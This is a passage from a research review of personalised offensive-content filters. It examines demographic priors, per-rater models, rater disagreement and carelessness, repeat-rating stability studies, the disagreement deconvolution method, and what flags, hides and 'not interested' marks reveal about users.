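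Nationality can still be relevant. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 90% in country B would call a post hateful. Two people from A agree if both say yes or both say no, so they agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A person from A and a person from B agree 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The countries differ by 30 percentage points, yet people from A agree more often with people from B than with each other, because A is more divided. So when agreement within a country is low, a filter can't determine one user's opinion from nationality, but the national average may still be a better starting point than the world average.

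Cai and Zafarani tried to do better by modelling combinations of traits, such as being male, American and Christian. Their system pools the labels of everyone who shares a combination, learns a list of numbers for each combination, and describes a person as a weighted mixture of all the combinations that fit. It was right 77.4% of the time, against 76.4% for the best competing model, which also knew the raters' backgrounds. Removing the description of the person lowered the system's accuracy to 76.2%, so the description added about one correct prediction in a hundred. Cai and Zafarani divided the data by post, so the test raters were not new to the system.

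They also doubt that their model captures culture. They gave a version of it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by "female" or "male", expecting each sex to be more sensitive to insults against itself. The model predicted higher scores for women than for men in both cases. It may have learned only that women are somewhat stricter in general.

### Starting from a group prior

A group average can still be useful when a system has no other information about a user. In the simple model, the system would start an LGBTQ+ user at a strictness of 0.5 instead of 0. If the estimated gap is right and applies to the platform's users, this will lower the average error across the group, even though the prediction for any one member is poor.

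Small effects also matter more when a decision covers many people. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models demographic profiles and asked them to predict offensiveness ratings. The profiles improved predictions slightly and inconsistently for individuals, but more clearly for the average rating of a group or a whole population. Averaging over *n* people divides the variance from their individual differences by *n* and leaves the difference between groups intact. This helps a platform that sets one policy for a community, but not a personal filter, which serves only one user.

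Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text, and in two of the three datasets none explained more than 2.6%. Demographics are somewhat more informative than these figures suggest, because much of the variation can't be predicted from any profile. In the simple model, even perfect knowledge of people's strictness would explain only about 17% of the variation in answers to a contested post. Still, two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

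*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a follow-up to the culture model, proposes using such weak evidence cautiously. The system predicts mainly from the text and adjusts for demographics mostly when the text leaves the prediction uncertain. The gains were mostly on posts that people disagreed about.

The main objection to a group prior is that it stereotypes users. It treats a lenient gay user as strict because other gay users are, and it makes most of its errors on people who are unlike their group. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as a monolith, and Jaggi and colleagues raise the same concern.

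Language models can make the problem worse by exaggerating the differences between groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with those of real raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters scored posts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) to answer as a Black rater raised their scores by 0.080. For women, the real difference was 0.003 and the models' shift was 0.039. On offensiveness, the models matched Black raters' answers less well when told to answer as a Black rater than when given no profile.

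With no demographic information, the models matched White, college-educated raters best, so leaving the profile out doesn't make a model neutral either. A system meant to start from the population average should therefore calculate it from a representative set of ratings instead of using a language model's default.

The best reply to the stereotyping objection is that the prior is temporary, because the user's own ratings should outweigh it as she adds more. The table shows how quickly this happens in the simple model if the posts are contested, the user is close to average and her group starts at 0.5.

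| Contested posts rated | Share of the group adjustment left | Effect on the chance of flagging a contested post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 points |
| 4 | 50% | 6 points |
| 12 | 25% | 3 points |
| 20 | 17% | 2 points |
| 60 | 6% | 1 point |

Half the adjustment remains after four ratings, so two users who gave identical answers to the same four posts would get different filters because one of them is gay. Some people will find that unacceptable however small the difference, and the gain in accuracy is too slight to argue strongly against them. Survey questions about attitudes avoid asking for a protected trait, and they helped the prompted models more than demographics did. They are not fully private, though, since Jaggi and colleagues could guess gender correctly from the answers 63% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common one.

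The reply also assumes that the system weighs the two kinds of evidence correctly, but a language model given both in a prompt may not. When Cai and Zafarani prompted Llama 2 with a rater's past labels, the model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.5%. When they also added the rater's background, it fell to 60.3%.

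## Comparisons across users: whose judgments are predicted badly

A filter can score well on average and still fail some users. If it is right 80% of the time for 95 of 100 users and 50% of the time for the other five, its average accuracy is 78.5%, even though it does no better than a coin toss for those five.

The way researchers average scores can change which model wins. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, tested several models on 9,814 tweets that 819 raters had judged for offensiveness. One model learned only from the majority's label for each tweet. Another processed the text the same way for every rater but had a separate output layer for each. The model with separate layers had the higher macro F1 when every rating counted equally (74.2% against 72.0%), but the lower one when every rater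 counted equally (61.9% against 66.8%). The first average mostly reflects the raters who labelled the most tweets, and the model had plenty of data on them. A platform that looked only at that average would therefore choose the model that was worse for its average user.

### Raters who disagree with the rest

To find out who gets bad predictions, Lowmanstone and colleagues measured the error of each of their 15 algorithms for individual raters in 46 datasets. Their measure was the squared distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range so that different scales are comparable. They then fitted a regression:

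error = (level for this algorithm on this dataset) + β₁ × disagreement + β₂ × sparsity + γ × log(1 + number of test ratings)

Disagreement is how often a person's ratings differ from other raters' ratings of the same texts. Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the person did not rate. Both are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the error by 0.025, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a yes-or-no question, where a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, that is 2.5 more mistakes per 100 predictions. The link held when Lowmanstone and colleagues resampled the datasets and when they left out each family of algorithms in turn. Sparsity had no clear effect (0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003).

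Part of the link between prediction error and disagreement with other people is nearly automatic. One of the 15 algorithms predicts that a person will give a text the average of other people's ratings, so its error is the distance between her rating and that average. More capable models show a weaker form of this effect whenever they shrink an unusual person's estimate towards the average.

The disagreement score is also rough. It counts any different rating as a disagreement, so a person who always answers one step higher than everybody else gets the maximum score, although a model could predict her perfectly by adding one to the others' rating. The score also depends on which texts a person rates. The average rater disagrees with half of the others on a text that splits raters evenly, but with only 18% on one that splits them 90 to 10. The regression adjusts for the dataset and the algorithm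 but not for the texts, so if raters judged different kinds of text, someone with ordinary opinions who was given contested posts could look like a dissenter who is hard to predict.

### Adding ratings or comparing people

The result for sparsity seems to contradict studies in which predictions improve as people supply more ratings. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) held the number of raters fixed and varied how many ratings each one contributed. Across seven datasets, the gain from including the rater's identity in a model's input correlated at 0.47 with the number of ratings per rater. On most datasets, the gain levelled off after a couple of hundred ratings per rater. The learning curves of Kanclerz and colleagues also rose with the first few ratings.

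These studies add data for the same people, or at least for the same number of people, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compare a person who rated a lot with another who rated little. Those two people may differ in ways that hide the benefit of more ratings. The table gives the accuracy of a model's predictions for two invented raters who disagree with other people equally often, one because she has firm but unusual views and the other because she works in a hurry.

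| Rater | After 5 ratings | After 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, unusual views | 70% | 82% |
| Works in a hurry | 62% | 70% |

The model predicts both raters' judgments better as they supply more ratings. But if the first rater supplied five ratings and the second supplied 50, the model would be right 70% of the time for each, and comparing the two would make extra ratings look useless.

In some of the 46 datasets, sparsity also varied little between raters. All six raters in HS-Brexit, a set of tweets about Brexit and immigration, judged all 1,120 tweets, so their sparsity differs only because of the random split into training and test data. That split would typically shift a rater's total by about seven, which the regression still counts as a full standard deviation. At the other extreme, Lowmanstone and colleagues cut large datasets down to 10,000 texts and 500 raters. For the Berkeley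 ratings, that leaves about four per person, so one standard deviation is probably a couple of ratings. An average over such datasets is weak evidence about the difference between four ratings and 60.

How much a shortage of ratings lowers accuracy also depends on the model. Mokhberian and colleagues compared accuracy for the quarter of raters who had contributed least with accuracy for everyone else. On the offensive tweets, the gap was 0.14 for the model with a separate layer per rater and 0.06 for their own model, which adds a learned list of numbers for each rater to the text and then uses one shared output layer. The majority model uses no information about individual raters, so its gap of 0.03 must reflect who the less active raters were or what they judged. Most of the remaining 0.11 in the separate-layer model's gap probably comes from training a whole layer on a few ratings. On their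 other two datasets, though, the model with separate layers had no larger gap than the majority model.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that privacy-minded people could withhold ratings without much loss of accuracy, but acknowledge that a correlation can't confirm this. The correlation is weak support for the advice because the study never removed anyone's ratings to test how the predictions for that person would change. A user deciding whether to rate ten more posts needs to know that.

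### Unpopular or careless?

Lowmanstone and colleagues take the link between disagreement and error as evidence that current algorithms are biased towards people with popular opinions. Careless raters could also produce this link. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will disagree, on average, with half of the other raters, and no model can be expected to predict her answers more than half the time. She would strengthen the link even though her answers reflect no opinion. The study relied on the datasets' creators to have removed such raters.

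Careless raters don't usually answer at random, however. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets that had kept the answers of people who failed quality checks. These people were 19 of the 123 raters in DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings, and 40 of the 207 in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Most of them resembled the other raters in how varied their answers were and how well they agreed with other people. The ones who stood out, most visibly in DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time, so their ratings would be easier to predict from a few examples than those of sincere raters.

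As a result, filters that removed the raters who agreed least with others often removed sincere dissenters instead of spammers. In the survey of workers, no filter classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. If the 46 datasets are similar, carelessness can't explain most of the link between disagreement and error. But two collections are weak evidence for this, and a careless rater who looks ordinary on these measures may still be harder to predict than a careful one.

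A simulation can make carelessness equally common among people with popular and unpopular opinions, which real data can't guarantee. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held different opinions on some items. Each item received five ratings. Standard methods for combining ratings, which treat disagreement as error, misjudged the minority more often as the two groups' opinions moved apart. The researchers' own method, which estimates a separate answer for each group, recovered most of the minority's opinions. It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer minority ratings. Raising the rate of careless answers from zero to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority by only about 4%.

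Unpopular opinions can be hard to predict even when the people who hold them are as careful as anyone else. Some of the resulting errors are avoidable. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found this in *PAFO* for models that predict which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer, which is a different task from judging offence. On one benchmark, a personalised model was right 89.3% of the time for most users but only 70.3% of the time for the 15% with the least common preferences. Further training on data from this minority raised the model's accuracy for them to 86.7%, which could hardly have happened if their choices were mostly noise.

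The extra training also cut accuracy for the majority to 74.5%. Zhao and colleagues designed a single model to serve both groups. It reached 91.1% accuracy for the majority and 75.0% for the minority, so the minority got less than a third of the possible improvement.

The charge of bias against unpopular opinions is therefore partly right, but the 0.025 doesn't measure the bias, because it combines correctable neglect of unusual people with a shortage of ratings from people like them, differences between texts and some carelessness. Repeat ratings can help separate carelessness from conviction, because a person with settled views should give the same text the same label twice.

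### Very lenient raters

In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the survey by Kumar and colleagues to test how well models serve lenient people. They set a low bar for hatefulness, counting a comment as hateful for a rater if she rated it anything above "not at all toxic". They then picked out 155 "extreme" raters, who had answered "not hateful" on more than half of their comments when the most common answer was "hateful".

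One model learned the majority's labels, and the other had a separate output layer for each rater. The first three rows of the table give macro F1.

| Measure | Majority model | Per-user model |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.690 | 0.746 |
| Raters who were not very lenient | 0.693 | 0.746 |
| The 155 very lenient raters | 0.544 | 0.673 |
| Share of the lenient raters' hateful comments that the model caught | 0.866 | 0.441 |

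The per-user model helped the lenient raters more than twice as much as it helped the others, but predictions for the lenient raters were still the worst. Mokhberian and colleagues found a similar pattern for the quarter of raters who agreed with the majority least often. On the offensive tweets, the majority model's accuracy was 0.14 lower for these raters than for the rest, and both personalised models halved that gap.

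Much of what the per-user model learned about lenient raters was simply that they seldom object. For 62% of them, it predicted "not hateful" for every test comment. It had learned a base rate, meaning how often a person objects regardless of what she is reading. Suppose a rater called 3 of her 30 training comments hateful. A model that can't work out what those three have in common will still be right about nine times in ten if it always predicts "not hateful". In the simple model, her strictness is so low that *b* + *s* stays below 0 for every text she meets. Such a model treats a mild insult and a death threat alike, so it has no idea which tenth of the comments will offend her. (The probabilities behind its predictions might still rank some comments above others, in which case a lower cut-off would recover some of that information.)

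Moscato and colleagues report precision and recall figures that imply the lenient raters called about 21% of their test comments hateful. In every 100 comments, the per-user model caught about 9 of those 21 and wrongly flagged another 9. It was about 79% accurate, as was a filter that never flagged anything. Its macro F1 was higher than the filter's (0.673 against 0.44), so the model did learn to tell comments apart for some lenient raters, though it may only have picked out the comments most people would find worst.

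These results are hard to apply to a new user for two reasons. Every rater tested was also in the training data, and the model can't make predictions for anyone else, so this was not a cold-start test. Raters had also supplied an average of about 53 training ratings. Lenient raters could be included with as few as 12, while the others needed at least 35, so a shortage of data may explain some of the blanket predictions. Moscato and colleagues also used the test labels when choosing who counted as lenient. Some raters will have qualified because they happened to give lenient answers in the test itself, which favours a model that keeps predicting "not hateful".

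Relying on a user's base rate is riskier when the content changes. Moscato and colleagues also ran the models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes 2,563 explicitly hateful ones, such as a threat to shoot the next Muslim the speaker sees. The per-user model caught 86.6% of them when predicting for ordinary raters but only 41.8% when predicting for lenient ones. Moscato and colleagues see a risk that personalised filters will cater to users who tolerate extreme hate. But none of the 155 lenient raters had judged these sentences. The model extrapolated from their ratings of everyday rudeness, and a person who finds a lot of that "not at all toxic" may still be appalled by a threat to shoot someone.

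As a remedy, they added a second classifier, a language model prompted with European hate speech law. It overrode a personal prediction of "not hateful" when it classified a post as illegal with high enough confidence. The override changed average scores on the survey comments by less than 1%, and it raised macro F1 on HateCheck by more than 30 points for the lenient raters.

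## Repeat-rating experiments: do people agree with themselves later?

A profile can predict a person's later judgments only as far as those judgments are stable. If a user calls a post offensive today and harmless two weeks later, even a complete record of her past ratings won't show which answer she will give next. Researchers measure stability by having people label the same texts twice and calculating the share of labels that match, called within-person agreement.

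Few researchers check whether people give the same item the same rating twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported within-person agreement. Where those papers made the interval clear, people had usually rated the items again in the same session, so they could have repeated their first answers from memory.

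### Labelling the same texts two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues chose 50 texts from an offensive language dataset on which the original raters had disagreed, and asked American crowdworkers to label each as offensive or not. Two weeks later they invited the same people back. The 16 who completed both rounds repeated their labels 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time.

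An earlier experiment on hate speech produced almost the same within-person figure. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts twice, as hateful or not.

| | Offensive language (2025) | Hate speech (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters analysed | 16 | 22 |
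| Texts | 50, chosen for disagreement | 96 |
| Interval | Two weeks | Two to eight weeks |
| Within-person agreement | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Between-person agreement | 68.3% | 64.2% |
| Gap | 6.1 points | 10.3 points |

So people changed about one answer in four. They also change their answers to questions that sound far more objective than whether something is offensive. When the 16 raters in the later experiment judged whether one sentence follows logically from another, they repeated only 72.6% of their labels.

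Stability varied much more between people in the hate speech experiment, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Labeling at random both times would give about 50%, so the person at 20% may have mixed up the two labels in one of the rounds. Without that person, the average would be about 77%.

The hate speech experiment also tested the effect of language. Bilingual people tend to feel swearwords less strongly in their second language, so the researchers showed half of the texts in the other language the second time and expected more answers to change. Instead, raters agreed with themselves more often when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%). Eight of the 22 raters showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers suspect that 96 texts were too few to isolate any effect of language. Still, the result suggests that people weren't simply recognising the wording and repeating their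 earlier answers.

### What the six-point gap means for personalisation

Suppose each person has some chance of flagging a given text on any occasion. If everybody had the same chance, people would agree with each other exactly as often as with themselves, and a filter would have nothing to personalise, however much they disagreed. The gap between the two kinds of agreement therefore measures how far people really differ:

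within-person agreement − between-person agreement = 2 × variance of people's chances of flagging the same text

A gap of 6.1 points gives a variance of about 0.03, or a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. For a text that people flag 20% of the time on average, one person might have a 5% chance of flagging it and another a 35% chance. In the hate speech experiment, the standard deviation was 23 points.

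Two people disagreed on 31.7% of the offensive language labels, and one person disagreed with herself on 25.6% when she rated the same items again. People do differ in what they find offensive, but most of the disagreement comes from individuals' inconsistency with themselves, which a profile can't reduce.

The simple model of strictness predicts about as much wavering as was observed. Between-person agreement of 68% is what we would see if every text split people 80 to 20. For such texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in strictness, the model predicts within-person agreement of about 73%, close to the 74.4% observed. For the hate speech texts, it predicts about 70%, but 74.5% was observed. This larger gap could reflect stable differences between people beyond strictness, or a wider spread of strictness than the model assumes.

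The six-point gap is a rough estimate, however, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant. If the two kinds of agreement correlate across texts as strongly as they did in the hate speech experiment (0.62), the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points. That interval accounts for the choice of texts but not for the choice of the 16 people. Another 14 people started the study but did not finish it, and those who finished may have been more careful than most.

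The texts were also hard, though the 80–20 split suggests they were less evenly contested than intended. People are far more consistent about easier material. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), an annotator who relabelled 500 French comments for toxicity gave the same answer 97% to 98% of the time. That result comes from one person and a sample that wasn't selected for disagreement, but it is a reminder that the 74% figure describes borderline posts rather than a whole feed.

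Some borderline posts are more useful than others for building a user's profile. Abercrombie and colleagues sorted the 50 texts by within-person and between-person agreement. Only 18% were high on the first and low on the second, the pattern we would expect when people hold settled but different views. Another 30% were low on both, which suggests that the text was ambiguous or difficult. Two specialists then labelled the texts as subjective or ambiguous, but their labels did not explain the agreement scores. A system would probably have to ask people to rate the same texts twice to find the most useful ones.

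### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a person has a stable view of every text but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, by accident or on a whim. Her two answers match if she flips neither or both:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.744

This gives an *e* of about 0.15, so a system with perfect knowledge of her stable views would predict about 85% of her single answers. This is higher than 74.4% because a flip in either of two answers can make them disagree, whereas a prediction based on her stable view fails only if the one answer being predicted is a flip.

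The calculation assumes that:

- each flip is independent of the others, so she doesn't remember her first answer
- flips are equally likely in both directions
- her stable views don't change between the two rounds
- *e* is the same for every person and every text.

The last assumption makes the ceiling look higher than it probably is. Suppose people always give the same answer to 49% of the texts and toss a coin on the other 51%. They would still agree with themselves 74.4% of the time, but nobody could predict more than 74.4% of their answers. If the other assumptions hold, the ceiling for texts like these is between 74% and 85%.

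A filter with no personal information would come fairly close to the accuracy of a perfect profile. If *e* is 15% throughout, between-person agreement of 68.3% implies that two people's stable views match 87.5% of the time. Predicting the majority's view for everyone would then be right for 76% to 80% of answers, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the texts. A perfect profile would add only 5 to 9 percentage points. The same calculation for the hate speech experiment gives 8 to 15 points.

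*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the PluriHarms ratings of AI harm to measure how consistently each person scored similar prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. If inconsistency mostly makes people more lenient, a flag is better evidence of a user's views than a missing flag. Some of this gap may come from the scale itself, though, because a person who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

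Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether a stable view always exists. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings (unrelated to the filter of the same name), they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to people having no view, including a rater who gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

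The same can happen with a joke about a church, which a user might judge by how funny it is and, a few days later, by what it mocks. Asking how strongly she feels may help identify such cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and their slight preferences were less consistent than their strong ones.

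### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeat ratings to correct the scores of shared classifiers. A classifier normally gets full credit for matching the majority's label, so its score ignores the minority. The correction is meant to count the minority's settled views without counting people's slips. The paper's main example is a Google Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments, each labelled toxic or not by four to ten people, with about 100,000 repeat labels.

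The method has four steps:

1. Group the comments by the share of raters who called them toxic, and find how often people contradicted themselves in each group. For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, they did so 29.1% of the time.
2. Turn that rate into a flip probability, *f*, with the same equation that gave the 15% above. Here *f* is 17.6%.
3. Remove the flips from each comment's observed split. If a share *p* of raters called it toxic, the share whose stable view is "toxic" is (*p* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*). For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, this is 0.424/0.648, or 65%.
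4. Draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and score the classifier against them.

(For the third step, the paper's own example has 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% discarded. Those figures don't follow from the formula, but they leave nearly the same split, 66 to 34.)

Gordon and colleagues estimated noise for each group of similarly disputed comments, not for each rater. They would have preferred a separate estimate for every person and comment, but this would have required each person to label the same comment many times.

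They reported the results as ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) explains that a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best published model for the Jigsaw task had scored 0.95 against majority labels. After the correction, a classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored only 0.73.

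The often-cited fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. The 0.73 is the score of an ideal shared classifier that would get 1.0 on the usual test. A real model that Gordon and colleagues evaluated both ways fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A shared classifier could score above 0.73, which they treat as the limit, if it estimated the proportion of people who would object instead of answering only yes or no, as their ideal classifier does. It could then rank disputed comments between the clear cases, which would raise its ROC AUC.

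Flips, where raters contradict their own earlier answers, explain little of the ideal classifier's shortfall. The classifier scored 0.70 against the raw labels, and removing the flips raised this only to 0.73. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from stable disagreement between raters, which is encouraging for personalisation. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a shared filter can match at most 60% of their answers. If 17.6% of answers are flips, a filter that knew each rater's stable view would match about 82%.

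That 22-point advantage is far larger than the 5 to 9 points for the offensive language texts, partly because these comments divide people almost evenly. Memory may also have increased it. Crowdsourced datasets often repeat questions as attention checks, and if people saw the repeats soon after the originals, they may have remembered their answers. The flip probability would then be too low, and some passing reactions would count as settled views.

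Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the person's most frequent answer as their stable view. The results were moderately good. Applying the correction to one answer per person brought the accuracy score 27% closer to the score based on these stable views, but most of the error remained.

For datasets without repeats, they estimated the noise by predicting each person's labels from those of similar raters and treating the prediction errors as flips. This method would count a firm opinion that nobody else shares as noise, so it would be a poor way to judge whether an unusual user means what she says. Even with repeats, the deconvolution recovers only how many people hold each view and doesn't identify them.

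### Slips, moods and changes of mind

When a person's second label differs from her first, she may have slipped, been in a different mood or changed her mind. A system can average out slips by collecting more ratings, but after a change of mind it should give the old ratings less weight because they are misleading.

The time between ratings helps to separate slips from lasting changes, because slips are as common after a day as after a year, while changes accumulate. If each rating has a 15% chance of flipping at random, people agree with their earlier ratings about 74% of the time at any interval. If 10% of people's stable views also reversed each month, agreement would fall to about 70% after one month and 66% after two.

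In the hate speech experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline in consistency after the first two weeks, but few people returned late enough to make this a strong test. Two experiments on other labelling tasks found that consistency fell with time, one over a few days and the other over a month. Fading memory of the first answers could explain at least the early part of such a decline. A third round of labels would better show whether people's views are moving, because if they are, the third answers should match the second more often than the first.

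The effects of mood are harder to remove because a mood can affect many answers at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions push raters' judgments in a consistent direction, so collecting more ratings would not cancel the error, but they have no data on this. The same reasoning applies to anyone who rates four posts in one sitting, since a bad mood could affect all four ratings. Asking for one rating on each of four days would be safer.

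Desensitisation would shift a person's judgments towards leniency. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted news headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 Americans for 15 days. Participants then rated how unethical the behaviour was on a 100-point scale. Ratings averaged 79.40 for repeated stories and 80.85 for new ones. The effect was real but tiny, even though people had seen some of the headlines 16 times. The study repeated the same stories about companies, so it doesn't show whether months of reading insults make a person more tolerant of new ones.

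Rating can also teach people what to look for. In Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues' *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), 25 people identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The total number of labels on those 30 texts hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. Some of the changes were systematic, as people used the label "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more. Their confidence also rose.

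As people learn a rating task, they can come to agree with each other more than with their own earlier ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective a set of texts was, then scored the same texts again. The set included many texts on which the first scores had differed widely. The annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other than with their own earlier ones. A system that treated the first scores as two personal outlooks would have recorded differences that later shrank. Judging subjectivity is not the same as taking offence, but a new user may also need a few posts to work out what "offensive" means on a rating form, in which case her first four ratings could be the least representative ones she ever gives.

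### The missing test

The next experiment would be to build a profile from a person's ratings and test whether it predicts her judgments of new texts weeks later. A search of arXiv found no study that had done this for offensive content, though one may exist elsewhere.

Some studies come close to a repeat-rating experiment. For *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), participants marked 100 YouTube comments "keep" or "remove" and then built their own filters. The researchers tested each filter against its builder's own labels, but participants had supplied those labels before building the filters, not weeks later.

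Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) retested participants after two weeks in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and had a language model use the resulting profiles to predict answers it had not seen to questions about politics, religion and other social matters. The model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. The model's gain over always choosing the most common answer was therefore two-thirds of the gain from using participants' own earlier answers. Scoring the predictions against the later answers did not change which kind of profile did best.

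This is good evidence that a detailed profile can capture views that last at least two weeks. But a two-hour interview provides far more information than four ratings, and people may hold steadier opinions about religion than about a particular joke.

An experiment that would settle the question for offensive content could run as follows:

1. On the first day, participants rate 20 texts on several topics for their profiles, and another 20 for a same-day test.
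2. The researchers build profiles from the first 4, 12 and 20 ratings. They fix all their models at this point, including a shared one and a strictness-only baseline.
3. Four weeks later, participants rate 40 new texts and a few of the old ones. They do the same again after eight weeks.
4. A second group starts only in week four, to show whether rating texts has itself changed how the first group judges them.

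The researchers would assign texts to sessions at random, so that later scores could not drop just because the later texts were harder. With 300 people in the first group, the week-four test would have 12,000 predictions. If the detailed profile and the strictness-only baseline disagreed on 15% of these, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.35 percentage points. Allowing for similarities among each person's answers might double that, but the test could still detect a gain of 2 points.

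If the detailed profile beat the baseline on the first day but not in week four, it would have captured something about that day's session and little about the person. If it still beat the baseline in week four but not in week eight, people's repeat ratings of the old texts would help explain why. A matching fall in agreement with their first-day labels would mean that their views had changed and that the system needed to ask them again.

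## Behaviour in use: flags, hides and silence

A user of a live platform reports one post, hides another and scrolls past hundreds more. The filter has to infer from these actions what offended her, because nobody asks her to rate twenty posts and come back in four weeks. She may do any of these things for reasons unrelated to offence.

### What a flag, a hide or a long look can mean

A report is the most deliberate of these signals, but people seldom send one, and some reports are about disagreement or spam rather than offence. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of recommendation platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, about how they try to shape their feeds. Only three mentioned reporting and two mentioned blocking. They used these tools after offensive personal attacks, but also when they strongly disagreed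 with a creator's opinion.

Far more participants (21) had marked posts "not interested". Their reasons included adverts, poor quality and having seen too much of the same thing. Someone who loves football but is tired of it this week might mark a dozen football posts this way, and a filter that treated each mark as a complaint would hide her favourite subject.

Hiding a post can be even less informative. In 2015 Facebook found that some people hid almost every post in their feed, including ones they had liked or commented on. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* compares this to archiving email, and quotes a report that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. On those figures, the average person in the 5% hid posts about 108 times as often as the average person outside it. Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, explain that Facebook began to give less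 weight to hides from these people. This was a sensible way to correct for a habit, like allowing for someone who always answers 4 on a five-point scale.

A sincere flag can also look like an error. Bejar (2023), who worked at Facebook until 2015, told the US Senate that in half of the issues teenagers had flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outside observers. A model with one severity scale would treat such a flag as a slip or a sign of extreme strictness, but the teenager may have known something missing from the model's data, such as whom a joke was about.

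Long viewing is ambiguous because people look at things that shock them as well as things they enjoy. One participant in Li and colleagues' study had to mark related posts "not interested" several times after finishing a single long video. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to attract engagement. Compared with a feed in date order, the ranking showed users more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

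The best recent field comparison of inferred and stated preferences concerns interest, not offence. Meta picked viewing sessions on Facebook Reels at random and asked people how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they identified as matches were not. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. A rule that classified every video as a non-match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules (59.5%).

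A model trained on the survey answers was right 71.5% of the time. It still used predictions of people's behaviour as inputs, so behaviour is useful once a platform has checked it against what people say. Meta could run the same survey after a hide or a report and ask whether the post had offended the user. This would directly measure how often users who hide or report a post were offended by it.

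### What silence is worth

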